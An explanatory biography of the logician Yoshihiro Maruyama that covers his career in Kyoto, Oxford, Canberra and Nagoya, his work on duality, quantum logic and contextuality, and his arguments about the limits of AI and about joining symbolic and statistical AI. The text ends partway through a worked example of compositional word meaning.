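# Yoshihiro Maruyama: career and work in logic, artificial general intelligence and AI ethics

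## Career from Kyoto and Oxford to Canberra and Nagoya

Yoshihiro Maruyama (丸山善宏) is a Japanese logician and philosopher who is an associate professor in the Graduate School of Informatics at Nagoya University. He trained at Kyoto and Oxford and worked for several years at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He has written on mathematical logic, the foundations of quantum physics and the philosophy of science, and increasingly since the late 2010s on artificial intelligence.

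Nearly all of Maruyama's work uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. For example, a category theorist studies a geometric space by looking at how it maps to and from other spaces, leaving aside its internal makeup. If a logic and a physical theory have the same pattern of maps, one theorem can cover both.

Logic links AI to the rest of Maruyama's work. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical representations. A medical program, for example, might reason step by step from rules that link combinations of symptoms to diseases. Statistical AI, which includes neural networks, learns patterns from data and accounts for most of what people now call AI. In the abstract of *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* (2020), Maruyama treats the two as conflicting pictures of the mind and compares their conflict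 to the one between Bohr and Einstein over quantum theory. He wants to use category theory to join them, and thinks a joined system could in time become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the broad range of tasks humans can. That hope leads directly to the question of what would count as AGI, and less directly to the question of whether such a machine could be a moral agent.

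### Kyoto and Oxford

According to his CV, which he calls "extremely brief", Maruyama was born in Nara and earned bachelor's and master's degrees from Kyoto University and a doctorate from Oxford. Neither the CV nor the biography on his Australian National University staff page, *Yoshihiro Maruyama*, mentions doctoral study at Kyoto.

Maruyama began publishing long before he received his doctorate. His *Publications* page lists twelve major papers from 2009 to 2013. Most concern either many-valued logics, which allow more truth values than true and false, or duality, an exact correspondence between two kinds of structure, such as algebras of propositions and spaces of points, in which maps reverse direction. One, on reasoning about fuzzy belief, appeared in 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, five years before the first title on the list to mention AI.

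At Oxford he belonged to the Quantum Group in the Department of Computer Science. His thesis supervisors were Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke, whom the University of Oxford's *Quantum Group* page lists as the group's founders. Its current interests range from software for quantum computers to causality in quantum theory and reasoning with diagrams, so it suits a logician better than its name suggests. His thesis, *Meaning and Duality: From Categorical Logic to Quantum Physics*, is about 300 pages long. In the abstract of *Meaning and duality* (2017), he starts from the many dualities found across mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy, and sets out to identify how they are alike and how they differ. Oxford awarded the degree in May 2017, according to Nagoya University's March 2025 staff profile, *MARUYAMA Yoshihiro*.

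### The Hakubi fellowship

By that time he had been an assistant professor at Kyoto University for two years. The post was part of the Hakubi Project, which the university set up to hire promising young researchers as faculty and let them work on topics they choose.

Kyoto University's *Recruit information* (2014) sets out the terms for his intake. The university offered up to twenty posts, in any field from the humanities to the natural sciences, for five years at most. Each fellow received a salary and a separate research budget of roughly 1 to 4 million yen a year. The Hakubi Center had no laboratories, so fellows who needed one had to find a host elsewhere in the university. Fellows had to submit an annual report and give a presentation at the end. By 2018 the fellowship also freed them from teaching and administration and let them spend much of their time abroad after the first six months.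 Apart from the time limit, these terms seem very well suited to a theorist whose project does not clearly belong to one department.

There were 585 applicants for the twenty places. An expert committee read the applications, a second body interviewed candidates, and a steering committee made the final choice. The call asked for a doctorate "or equivalent research abilities", which allowed Maruyama to be appointed before he had finished his doctorate. The published list of appointees describes him as an Oxford D.Phil. student. The other appointees' proposed topics included neutron stars, the ultrafast movements of mantis shrimp and antisemitism in the works of Marcel Proust.

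His own proposal was "Categorical Foundations of Mathematics, Physics, and Language, and a Unified Image of the World". The project aimed at a common view of the sciences, which he calls categorical unified science, by using category theory as their common language without reducing them to one science. Kyoto University's alumni page, *Yoshihiro Maruyama*, lists him in the sixth cohort, with a term from April 2015 to March 2020.

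Maruyama received two state research grants in these years, and both included AI as an area in which to apply mathematical theory. The first, of 2.73 million yen, began in August 2015, and its title mentions applications to "Categorical Duality in Machine Learning". Its entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, is *The Categorical Unification of Foundations of Mathematics and of Quantum Physics*. The summary there lists the machine-learning result last, after two on the foundations of mathematics and quantum theory. That result concerned the kernel method, which classifies data by scoring how similar one item is to another. The second grant, of 4.16 million yen, started in 2017 and funded work on theorems about duality and about logics. Its plan in KAKEN mentions AI and robotics as fields for which the mathematics might later supply a foundation.

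### Canberra and quantum cognition

Maruyama moved to ANU in about 2019, apparently before his Hakubi term was up. The best evidence is his annual reports on a grant from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a state funding body. The fiscal 2018 report, *生命と認知の量子情報理論* ("Quantum Information Theory of Life and Cognition"), still lists him as an assistant professor at the Hakubi Center, and the fiscal 2019 report lists him as a lecturer at ANU. ANU later promoted him to senior lecturer.

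That grant came from PRESTO, a JST scheme for individual researchers. JST says PRESTO awards last up to three and a half years and are usually worth 30 to 40 million yen. In 2017 JST opened a PRESTO programme to bring quantum technology into the life sciences. *研究領域事後評価用資料* (2023), JST's review of the whole programme, records that 132 people applied in the first year and JST accepted twelve. Most of the twelve were building sensors and microscopes or working out the structure of proteins. Maruyama's was the mathematical project of the group and among the cheapest, at 27 million yen.

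His subject was quantum cognitive science, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model odd results in psychology experiments. Its models need not make any claim about what brains consist of, unlike the physicist Roger Penrose's older attempt to explain consciousness by quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside brain cells. Calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark and others counted heavily against Penrose's idea, because they indicated that quantum states in the brain would break down too fast. Maruyama's project ran from October 2017 to March 2021. In his final report, *生命と認知の量子情報理論*, he distinguished "material" quantum effects, the kind Penrose needed, from "structural" ones, which require only that the data have the same mathematical form.

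He then asked how far the likeness goes, using contextuality as the test. Measurement results are contextual when no single assignment of values, fixed regardless of what else is measured, can account for them. Researchers detect contextuality with Bell-type inequalities, which limit how strongly results can correlate if such an assignment exists. Quantum systems exceed this limit. So do people's answers in some psychology experiments, though specialists disagreed about what that meant. Maruyama concluded that the mechanisms differ. In physics, one system in a single fully specified state (a "pure state") can produce contextuality. In cognition, if Tegmark is right, it can come only from the collective behaviour of many indeterminate mental states. Correlations in cognition can also, in principle, exceed the quantum maximum. He fairly described this as a negative result for people who make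 their living from quantum cognitive science. The conclusion speaks well of the work, because a project with this title had an incentive to find that the two cases were the same.

Maruyama came to AI through a theory of meaning in language, built on the categorical version of quantum mechanics, that combines two approaches linguists usually keep apart. In one, the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts and the way grammar puts them together. In the other, the meaning of a word comes from the contexts in which people use it, which a computer can gather statistically from large amounts of text. He saw the combination as a small working model of how symbolic and statistical AI might fit together. A system that joined them would be capable of both deduction and induction, and so might develop into AGI. Nobody had settled what would qualify as AGI, so he formulated conditions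 for it and published a paper on them in 2020. His interest in ethics already appears in the same report, where he argued that a symbolic component could generate logical explanations of what a statistical system does, let engineers verify its programs formally, and hold ethical principles written in logic. These were expectations, and he called the work on joining the two kinds of AI preparatory.

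In *研究課題別事後評価結果*, JST's evaluation of his project, the assessors credited Maruyama with clarifying what quantum cognitive science is and hoped he would become a world leader among theorists of quantum biology. They also wrote that he had tried to explain his work to non-specialists through short, concrete examples, but not yet well enough, and that he would need this skill for the work to develop further. In his own report, Maruyama listed five invitations to write for general-interest academic magazines and two interview requests. In 2023 he published a book in Japanese, *Category Theory as a Theory of Everything*. These activities don't fully address the assessors' criticism, since readers of an intellectual magazine will accept more abstraction than a biologist at a project meeting who wants to know what the theory implies for an experiment.

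Maruyama won one of five best-paper awards at FUZZ-IEEE 2020, a conference on fuzzy systems, out of 466 papers by his count. ANU credits him with paper awards at the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence and the AGI conference series, and with Kyoto University's President Award.

Maruyama also began to collaborate more in Canberra. He is the sole author of every item up to 2021 on his list of major publications. Of the sixteen items from 2022 to 2024, eleven have co-authors. These joint papers include most of the applied ones, on subjects such as chemical design and the automated evaluation of scientific papers.

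### Funding for AI, and the move to Nagoya

While at ANU he joined a project in JST's Moonshot programme, which sets goals for 2050. JST selected the project in fiscal 2020 under the programme's third goal, to develop robots that learn and act on their own alongside people. It is led by Kanako Harada, a robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo. JST's *Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers* describes the project's aim as robots that carry out experiments in hazardous or microscopic settings and work with scientists as peers. By 2025 the robots were to interpret large sets of results and propose hypotheses that people might not think of. By 2030 they are meant to infer a scientist's intentions from that scientist's past work and run experiments that human scientists could not do alone.

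Harada's team distinguishes this from ordinary laboratory automation, in which a machine runs a fixed series of experiments and makes discoveries faster but not better. The team wants robots that choose what to try. JST's summary of the project divides the work into the robot's "body", its "brain" and the scientific uses. The "brain" part includes the mathematical foundations needed to express knowledge and skill in abstract form, and Maruyama works on these. The *Organization* page of Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers lists his part as "Categorical Foundations of Integrative AI Robotics for Next-Generation Science". He is in a group on AI theory with three other researchers, and other people on the project work on the microscopes, micro-tools and plant cells.

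A further JST grant, from its FOREST programme, focused on combining symbolic and statistical AI. JST's *創発的研究支援事業* ("Fusion Oriented REsearch for disruptive Science and Technology") presents the programme as long-term support for individuals who take on free and risky research without fear of failure. The project's title translates as "Creating a next-generation AI paradigm through the categorical integration of symbolic AI and statistical AI". In *2023年度 創発的研究支援事業 年次報告書*, the annual report for the project's first year (April 2023 to March 2024), Maruyama gave his affiliation as ATR, a private research institute in Japan. ATR had also hosted the last two years of his second Kyoto grant, so he kept a base in Japan during his years in Australia.

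In that report he justified the project by pointing to the weaknesses of large language models. He wrote that they can handle routine programming but fail at tasks that need strict proof, and he took this as a sign that statistical AI is incomplete without symbolic help. The observation has dated quickly, since AI systems now prove research-level theorems. Many of those proofs, however, go through a proof checker, a program that tests each step against explicit logical rules, so symbolic help has proved useful to that extent. Maruyama has a closer combination in mind, in which category theory supplies a single framework for statistical and symbolic AI. He also reported that ideas from category theory had improved performance on standard machine-learning datasets, though the one-page report gives no figures.

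ANU's page lists a fourth award, the LEADER grant from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT). It gives the total of his grants as about $4 million, without specifying which country's dollars. PRESTO's 27 million yen can be only a small part of that total.

Maruyama's senior lectureship in Canberra lasted until 2024, according to the Moonshot project's list. The Japanese version of his Nagoya University profile, *丸山 善宏*, shows that he was an associate professor there by 29 October 2024, and the profile of March 2025 gives the same position. He works in the Department of Complex Systems Science. Shogo Tanimura, whose part of the Moonshot project is a mathematical theory of scientific intelligence, works in the same department. ANU now lists Maruyama as an honorary senior lecturer, but the biography on that page still describes his previous job.

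## Duality, quantum logic and the unity of science

Maruyama's 2017 Oxford thesis, *Meaning and duality*, grew out of about eight years of papers on duality. In the abstract, he aims to explain how a duality arises, changes and breaks down. One result he lists is a duality between domains, which computer scientists use to model computation, and convex structures, which generalise shapes without dents. Finding such a duality had been an open problem. He also connects duality to logic and quantum physics, in work he had partly published in 2013 and 2014.

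### Stone's theorem and its extensions

The model for all this is a theorem that the American mathematician Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s. If the only question is whether it is raining, there are two basic possibilities, or atoms, "it is raining" and "it is dry". Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these atoms yield exactly four propositions: one that is never true, the two atoms themselves, and "it is raining or dry", which is always true. These four form a Boolean algebra, a system of propositions that obeys the rules of classical logic.

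The points of the space are the ways of marking all four propositions in the algebra true or false without breaking those rules. There are only two, a rainy day and a dry day, because exactly one atom must be true. The subsets of the space give back the algebra. They are the empty set, {rainy day}, {dry day} and the whole space, which are the four propositions again, with intersection as "and", union as "or" and complement as "not".

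| | Never | Raining | Dry | Raining or dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry day | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Duality reverses the direction of maps. Suppose a finer space has three points: a stormy day, a drizzly day and a dry day. Ignoring how hard it rains gives a map from this space to the two-point space. Propositions are mapped the other way, so "it is raining", a subset of the two-point space, becomes {stormy, drizzly} in the three-point space.

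Stone's theorem also covers infinite algebras, where some subsets of the space match no proposition. The space then needs a topology, which specifies which subsets are open, and the propositions correspond to the subsets that are both open and closed. *The Dynamics of Duality* (2017), an essay by Maruyama that draws on the thesis, describes how this correspondence changes with the logic. In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "p or not p" always holds, propositions correspond to open subsets that are also compact. Compactness makes them behave somewhat like finite sets. The complement of a compact open subset may not be compact and open, so a proposition may have no exact opposite.

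His papers of 2009 to 2012 deal mainly with many-valued and modal logics. Suppose a many-valued logic adds a third truth value, "half true". "It is a good day for a walk" might then be true of the dry day and half true of the rainy one. Each proposition now gives each point one of three values, so there are 3² = 9 propositions on two points instead of 2² = 4. Recovering the points from the algebra often requires adding relations to the space. The more operations on truth values the logic can express, the less of this added structure is needed, and for a logic that can express all of them, Stone's own kind of space is enough.

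Modal logic adds "possibly" and "necessarily", which correspond to arrows between points. If an arrow leads from the rainy day to the dry day, "possibly dry" is true on the rainy day.

In many of these dualities, the set of truth values is an algebra on one side and a space on the other. Mathematicians used to call such an object "schizophrenic". Maruyama wrote in 2014 that the word might be inappropriate but had no accepted substitute. In the thesis he uses "Janusian", after Janus, the two-faced Roman god.

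### Chu spaces and quantum states

In classical physics, measurable quantities can be multiplied in any order, and a theorem of Israel Gelfand pairs the algebras they form with spaces, called their duals. In quantum theory the order matters, and no purely topological space can be the dual of the resulting algebra. Maruyama calls this kind of failure "disduality". A more limited duality still holds if one keeps only yes-or-no measurements and requires less structure than a topology.

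He finds it with Chu spaces. A Chu space is a table like the one above: a set S of states, a set A of questions, and a function e that gives a value e(s, a) for each state s and question a. Its dual is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt wrote that Stone duality reduces "simply to matrix transposition", and Maruyama, in *From Operational Chu Duality to Coalgebraic Quantum Symmetry* (2013), agrees that Pratt had good reasons for saying so. But the hard part is working out from the entries what structure the states and questions must have.

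Samson Abramsky, one of Maruyama's supervisors, had already represented quantum systems as Chu spaces and, in *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009), as coalgebras, which describe systems that change step by step. The Chu space of a quantum system is a table whose rows are the possible states φ and whose columns are yes-or-no measurements. Each measurement is represented by a projector P, which picks out a subspace of the state space. The entry is the probability of "yes", which the Born rule gives as e(φ, P) = ⟨φ|Pφ⟩ / ⟨φ|φ⟩. For the question "is the spin up?", the entry is 1 for an electron whose spin points up and ½ for one whose spin points right.

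Maruyama shows how to recover states from measurements and measurements from states. Each state corresponds to the measurement that is certain to give "yes" for that state alone. Going from states to measurements takes two steps. The first starts with any set of states and finds all the states orthogonal to every member, meaning that some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. The second finds all the states orthogonal to those. The sets that come back unchanged are the yes-or-no measurements. The set {up, right} does not, because no state is orthogonal to both, so the first step gives the empty set and the second gives every state. For a single spin, then, the only measurements are "never", "always" and one for each state, whereas in the weather example every set of points was a proposition.

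Physicists already knew this correspondence for individual systems, as he acknowledges. He added an account of the maps and a general theorem that yields similar dualities for topological spaces, measurable spaces and convex structures. He then applied the idea to quantum symmetries, the transformations of states that preserve the probabilities of passing from one state to another. Abramsky's coalgebraic version first fixed a set of measurements, then glued together the results for every possible set. Since the states determine the measurements, Maruyama could leave out the gluing. This is a tidier treatment of known physics. He returned to the subject in a 2022 journal article. The most illuminating part seems to be his observation that "duality is possibilistic, whilst symmetry is probabilistic". The duality depends only on which entries equal 1, but the symmetries depend on the values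 in between.

### A quantum logic with "every" and "some"

To cover "every" and "some" as well, Maruyama uses the hyperdoctrine, a structure that F. William Lawvere introduced in the late 1960s. *Dialectica Logical Principles* (2021) describes it as essentially a generalisation of the operation that takes each set to its collection of subsets.

A hyperdoctrine starts with a category C of types, the kinds of thing one can talk about, such as people and drinks. It assigns to each type X an algebra P(X) of the predicates that apply to X. For example, "y is hot" belongs to P(drinks), and "x likes y" belongs to P(people × drinks). Every map between types translates predicates in the reverse direction, by substitution. In symbols, a hyperdoctrine is a functor P: Cᵒᵖ → Alg(T), where Alg(T) contains the algebras of the chosen logic and "op" marks the reversal.

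Quantifiers come from the map that drops a variable. Dropping the person from a pair of a person x and a drink y leaves the drink, so "y is hot" can also be read as a predicate of pairs. "Someone likes y" is the strongest predicate of drinks that follows from "x likes y", so it entails "y is hot" exactly when "x likes y" entails "y is hot" for all pairs. "Everyone likes y" is the weakest predicate of drinks that entails "x likes y" for every x. Category theorists call "some" a left adjoint and "every" a right adjoint. A further condition ensures that substituting before quantifying gives the same result as substituting afterwards.

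In *Duality Theory and Categorical Universal Logic* (2014), Maruyama shows that dualities supply hyperdoctrines. He uses the half of a duality that turns a space X into the algebra Hom(X, Ω) of functions from X to the truth values Ω. If X is a plain set and Ω is {0, 1}, the result is the ordinary semantics of classical logic. If X is a topological space and the propositions are open sets, the quantifier "some" always exists but "every" may not, because an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open. The reverse holds for convex sets, whose intersections are always convex but whose unions may not be.

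For quantum logic he goes back to plain sets and lets Ω be the set of projectors on a Hilbert space, the mathematical state space of a quantum system. A predicate then assigns each element of X a projector instead of "true" or "false". "Every" is interpreted as the intersection of the corresponding subspaces, and "some" as the smallest closed subspace that contains them all. These always exist, so the logic has both quantifiers. He proves that it also supports higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over predicates.

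Maruyama drops Frobenius reciprocity, a classical law that standard categorical treatments usually assume, because it fails in quantum logic. Under this law, "A, and B holds for some x" means the same as "for some x, both A and B hold". Let A be "the spin points right", and let B be "the spin points up" for one value of x and "the spin points down" for the other. "Up or down" is always true of a spin, so the first statement reduces to "the spin points right". But "right and up" is never true, and neither is "right and down", so the second statement is never true.

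He also proves that a statement can be derived in the predicate version of Claudia Faggian and Giovanni Sambin's quantum calculus exactly when it holds in all his models. By his account, earlier categorical work by Chris Heunen and Bart Jacobs had no such theorem and could handle the quantifier "every" only in the classical case. The theorem covers models built from any algebra of Faggian and Sambin's logic, so it does not show that their calculus captures everything true of Hilbert spaces.

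The paper ends with a proposal to join two traditions. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann's quantum logic deals with propositions about a system, while the categorical quantum mechanics of Abramsky and Bob Coecke, Maruyama's other supervisor, deals with how systems combine and change. Because a hyperdoctrine keeps types separate from predicates, Maruyama suggests using Abramsky and Coecke's categories for the types and Birkhoff and von Neumann's algebras for the predicates. He only sketches the idea in a few lines, without proving any results about it.

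### Contextuality in physics and in people

The quantum table gives the probability of each answer, but leaves open whether the answer existed before anyone asked. Bell-type inequalities test that assumption. Take four yes-or-no questions A, B, A′ and B′, and ask only certain pairs of them together. The lecture slides *Context beyond physics* (2019) use "is it big?", "is it black?", "is it round?" and "is it heavy?". Score "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and suppose each question has a fixed answer whatever else one asks. Then

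AB + BA′ + A′B′ − B′A = B(A + A′) + B′(A′ − A).

One bracket on the right must be 0 and the other 2 or −2, so the sum is always 2 or −2, and its average over many trials lies between those limits. This is the CHSH inequality, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. In experiments on pairs of entangled particles, where the A questions concern one particle and the B questions the other, the average can reach 2√2, about 2.83. This is the maximum in quantum theory, although the arithmetic maximum is 4. The slides illustrate the case of 4 with a version of the liar paradox: A reads "B is true", B reads "A′ is true", A′ reads "B′ is true", and B′ reads "A is false". Any three of these requirements can be met together, but not all four.

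In an experiment that Yearsley and Halliwell (2019) discuss, Irina Basieva and colleagues had each participant choose dishes from a menu for two of three courses, one dish high in calories and the other low. Any two courses can satisfy this rule, but a full three-course meal can't satisfy it for every pair, because with only two calorie levels, at least two of the three dishes must have the same level.

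Maruyama compared such results with the quantum ones in a 2018 talk at Purdue University, a 2019 conference paper called *Contextuality across the Sciences*, and a 2021 journal article. In the abstract of *Quantum contextuality and cognitive contextuality* (2021), he accepts that violations in cognitive experiments formally show contextuality, but denies that they ever show the brain is indeterministic. As in his PRESTO report, he attributes the violations partly to the collective behaviour of many mental states, but he also points to the special structure of the experiments. The menu test fits the second explanation well, since its instructions alone create the conflict. His slides for the 2018 talk, *Contextuality of Reason, Contextuality of Reality, and the Nature of Probabilities Involved*, include a "Classical Brain Assumption" based on Max Tegmark's calculations, so at that stage he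 did not need the experiments to prove that the brain is classical.

Other researchers dispute whether the usual inequalities apply to such data. The derivation above assumes that the answer to A stays the same whether B or B′ accompanies it. If even the average answer shifts, one question is directly influencing another, which physicists call signalling. Andrei Khrennikov found that signalling was statistically significant in every cognitive experiment of this type done when he wrote, and considers this a possible objection to using quantum theory for cognition. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2016), in *Advanced Analysis of Quantum Contextuality in a Psychophysical Double-Detection Experiment*, agree that behavioural data typically show signalling and that this rules out the traditional tests.

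Their remedy, a theory called Contextuality-by-Default, treats "A asked with B" and "A asked with B′" as separate variables. In the four-question test, the limit rises from 2 to 2 plus the total shift in the average answers, so that direct influence alone cannot produce a violation. Basieva's team used a modified inequality of this kind. In 2023, *Contextuality and context-sensitivity in probabilistic models of cognition*, an article in *Cognitive Psychology*, referred to mounting evidence that cognition is sometimes contextual and not merely sensitive to context. Maruyama's starting premise therefore looks sound for some experiments, provided that they are not judged by the unmodified inequality.

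### One language for many sciences

Maruyama also used contextuality as an image of modern knowledge. In *The Dynamics of Duality*, he considers whether specialised fields might each make sense locally yet not fit into a single whole, like the pairs of dishes on the menu. He tried to respond to that fragmentation with his Hakubi project at Kyoto. Kyoto University's page on the project describes "Categorical Unified Science" as a theory of everything as structural networks that aims to "re-enchant" the world. The word comes from the historian Morris Berman, who argued that modern science had split fact from value and ought to reunite them.

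The project also has Japanese sources. Nishi Amane, who introduced much of Western philosophy to Japan in the nineteenth century, had a programme called "Interweaving a Hundred Sciences". The Kyoto School, a group of twentieth-century philosophers around Nishida Kitarō, drew on both Western and Buddhist thought. One of them, Nishitani Keiji, held that modernity had left people with three conflicting worldviews, centred on nature, humanity and God, and called building a unified one the fundamental challenge of the age. Maruyama made this the project's ultimate aim.

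He finds a closer link in Nishida's "absolutely contradictory self-identity", the idea that opposites such as unity and plurality are identical while remaining opposed. He argues that duality is a precise way to equate two things while keeping them different. The comparison is suggestive but thin, because Maruyama sets aside the details of Nishida's argument and keeps only its pattern. Nishida applied that pattern to one dichotomy after another, but a mathematical duality must be proved in each case, and some fail, as with the quantum algebras. Maruyama himself says that the equivalence of two conceptions of space, as a collection of points and as a structure of regions, can be proved, but that the equivalence of realist and antirealist accounts of meaning can only be argued for.

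He brought the programme to general readers in 万物の理論としての圏論 (*Category Theory as a Theory of Everything*), a 222-page book that Seidosha published in December 2023, according to the National Diet Library. The book starts with categorical unified science, then covers duality, then matter, life and cognition, and then quantum information. The publisher describes category theory as a way to cope with both the flood of knowledge and its fragmentation.

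A shared formal language does not unify the sciences by itself. The same kind of equation describes the spread of heat and the price of a stock option, but nobody concludes that physics and finance are one science. Maruyama answers this objection by proposing "pluralistic unity", in which two theories share a structure but neither is subordinate to the other or to a third theory. His proposal differs both from the single unified science that the Vienna Circle wanted in the 1920s and 1930s and from the disunity of the sciences that philosophers associated with Stanford, such as Patrick Suppes and Peter Galison, defended.

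This works best where there is a theorem. Stone duality provides more than a common vocabulary, because it lets a logician translate a question about propositions into one about spaces and translate the answer back. Elsewhere the objection still largely holds, as Maruyama's own comparison of minds and particles shows. Both can violate Bell-type inequalities, but he concluded that they do so for different reasons. The common mathematics helped him state the difference precisely, but physics and psychology still need separate explanations. A pluralist can accept that, but it makes the "theory of everything" in the book's title much weaker than what physicists usually mean by the phrase.

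## From philosophy of mind to the conditions of general intelligence

Maruyama's writing on AI began with a 2016 chapter on the American philosopher John Searle and his well-known 1980 argument that computers cannot understand anything. Maruyama published the chapter while still a doctoral student.

### The Chinese Room and other limits

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in messages written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by the characters' shapes, and the replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only handles symbols by rule. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes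 two conclusions. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but can't produce real understanding. If so, the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's, is inadequate. The broad one is that human minds are not computational systems and must come from biological processes.

Maruyama approached the argument through the philosophy of language. Michael Dummett held that understanding a language must be able to show itself in use. The room's use of Chinese is faultless, so anyone who denies that it understands must think that meaning can go beyond anything use could reveal. Philosophers call this view semantic realism, and in the chapter's abstract Maruyama concludes that Searle is committed to it. A follower of Dummett therefore has no reason to accept the Chinese Room, but the conclusion doesn't refute Searle,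 who could accept being called a semantic realist.

The chapter also covers Searle's less famous argument, that nothing is a computer in itself. Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* criticises Searle's terms but keeps a version of the point, that a device is a digital computer because somebody has assigned labels to its internal states, for example by counting one voltage as 0 and another as 1. Maruyama used the argument against the idea that the whole universe is a computer, which the physicists David Deutsch and Seth Lloyd have defended. If computing depends on an observer, and the world exists independently of observers, as Searle believed, the universe cannot be a computer in itself. Maruyama thought the idea might still be tenable for someone who rejects the second premise, as the physicist John Wheeler did.

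In 2018 he examined two more arguments about the limits of AI, the frame problem and the Lucas-Penrose argument. He described the paper in its subtitle as a structural analysis of such arguments.

The frame problem arose in symbolic AI. Suppose a robot can perform 10 actions in a world described by 100 facts. When it moves a cup, the cup's position changes, but its colour and the lamp's position don't. A programmer who writes this as logical rules has to cover about 1,000 combinations of action and fact, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged. Philosophers ask the broader question of how any reasoner can ignore irrelevant facts without first checking whether they are relevant.

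The Lucas-Penrose argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, argued that people can see that the statement is true, so the human mind cannot be such a system. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people may have no way of knowing whether a system complex enough to match a human mind is consistent. If the argument worked, it would apply to neural networks too, since they also run on computers, whereas the frame problem mainly affects AI built from explicit rules.

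Gödel appears again in the title of an essay Maruyama wrote for the June 2019 issue of *Gendai Shisō* ("Contemporary Thought"), a Japanese magazine of ideas. The title also names the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and accelerationism, a family of views that favour speeding up technological and economic change. The subtitle groups all three under "The Modernist Transformation of Worldviews and its Backlash".

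Later that year he wrote his sharpest piece, *Category Theory of Consciousness* (Maruyama, 2019), against an attempt by others to explain consciousness with category theory. In the abstract, he calls the theory "allegedly categorical" and an example of "fashionable nonsense", which is also the title of a book co-written by Alan Sokal, the physicist who in 1996 got a cultural studies journal to publish a parody full of meaningless physics. Maruyama asks what it would take to define both consciousness and the categories that supposedly describe it.

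This standard is demanding. A category consists of objects, maps between them and a rule for following one map with another, so anyone who proposes a category of conscious experiences has to say what a map from one experience to another is. Otherwise the theorems have nothing to apply to. Maruyama accepted that category theory had achieved little so far in the life and cognitive sciences, but credited it with "striking success" in AI and language processing. It is fair to judge his own AI papers by the same standard.

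### Joining rules and statistics

*Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* (2020) is the longest statement of his proposal. It likens the split in AI to the dispute between Bohr and Einstein, and focuses mainly on the disagreement between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Chomsky complained that better statistics approximate a body of text more closely, but that nobody learns anything about language from them. By the same method, he said, one could film the view from a window, feed endless tapes into a computer and predict what will happen next better than any physics department, without doing any physics. Norvig replied that languages are the accidental products of evolution and culture, so only probabilistic models can describe them.

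Maruyama compares Chomsky to Einstein, who expected to find a deterministic theory beneath the probabilities of quantum mechanics, and Norvig to Bohr, who did not. Bell's theorem largely settled the dispute in Bohr's favor. Nobody has proved anything comparable about AI, and Maruyama takes this as a reason to hope that the two sides can be reconciled.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in 1991 for combining neural networks with logical systems, because neural networks reasoned poorly and logical systems could not represent loose, uncertain analogies. Maruyama adds an argument from Immanuel Kant, comparing statistical AI to what Kant called sensibility, the capacity to receive impressions, which animals share. He compares symbolic AI to understanding and reason, which Kant reserved for rational beings. Maruyama suggests that if Kant was right, statistical AI may never reach the human level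 by itself.

The argument from Kant is the weakest part of the case, because a classification of mental abilities doesn't settle how to build them. A statistical system might learn to reason. Maruyama acknowledges this possibility, writing that either logic or statistics might turn out to simulate the whole mind, and cites evidence that deep learning was already making automated theorem proving more efficient. His general view is widely shared, though. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* But experts in this field have often had to revise their opinions.

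Maruyama distinguishes three levels of integration between symbolic and statistical methods. At the first, engineers combine the two for a single task. For example, a neural network might suggest proofs and a logical program check them. At the second, which he calls modular, the symbolic and statistical parts stay separate but work together on many tasks. At the third, which he calls seamless, a single mechanism does both. A Markov logic network, for example, attaches a weight to each logical rule, so a situation that breaks a rule becomes less likely instead of impossible. He doesn't rank seamless systems above modular ones, since a modular system can use new results from either field without adapting them.

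### How grammar can direct statistics

His example of the modular kind is the model of meaning in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), by his former supervisor Bob Coecke and two colleagues, Sadrzadeh and Clark. The model starts with statistics on which words occur near each other. If "dog" occurs in some text near "eat" 6 times, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times, its vector is (6, 5, 7). Words with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. But adding the vectors of the words in a phrase loses their order, so "house boat" and "boat house" get the same vector.

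To keep the order, they use a grammar devised by the mathematician Joachim Lambek, in which every word has a type. A noun has type n. A verb like "likes" has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it forms a sentence, s, once it has one noun on its left and another on its right. "Alice likes Bob" therefore has the types

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s.

The first n cancels nʳ, the last n cancels nˡ, and only s is left, so the words form a sentence. The grammar and the vectors have the same categorical structure, so Coecke and colleagues can turn each cancellation into a vector calculation.

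Here is a small case with invented numbers. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1), and let "likes" be a matrix M whose rows stand for the subject and whose columns stand for the object:

| | Object: Alice | Object: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: Alice | 0 | 0.9 |
| Subject: Bob | 0.2 | 0 |

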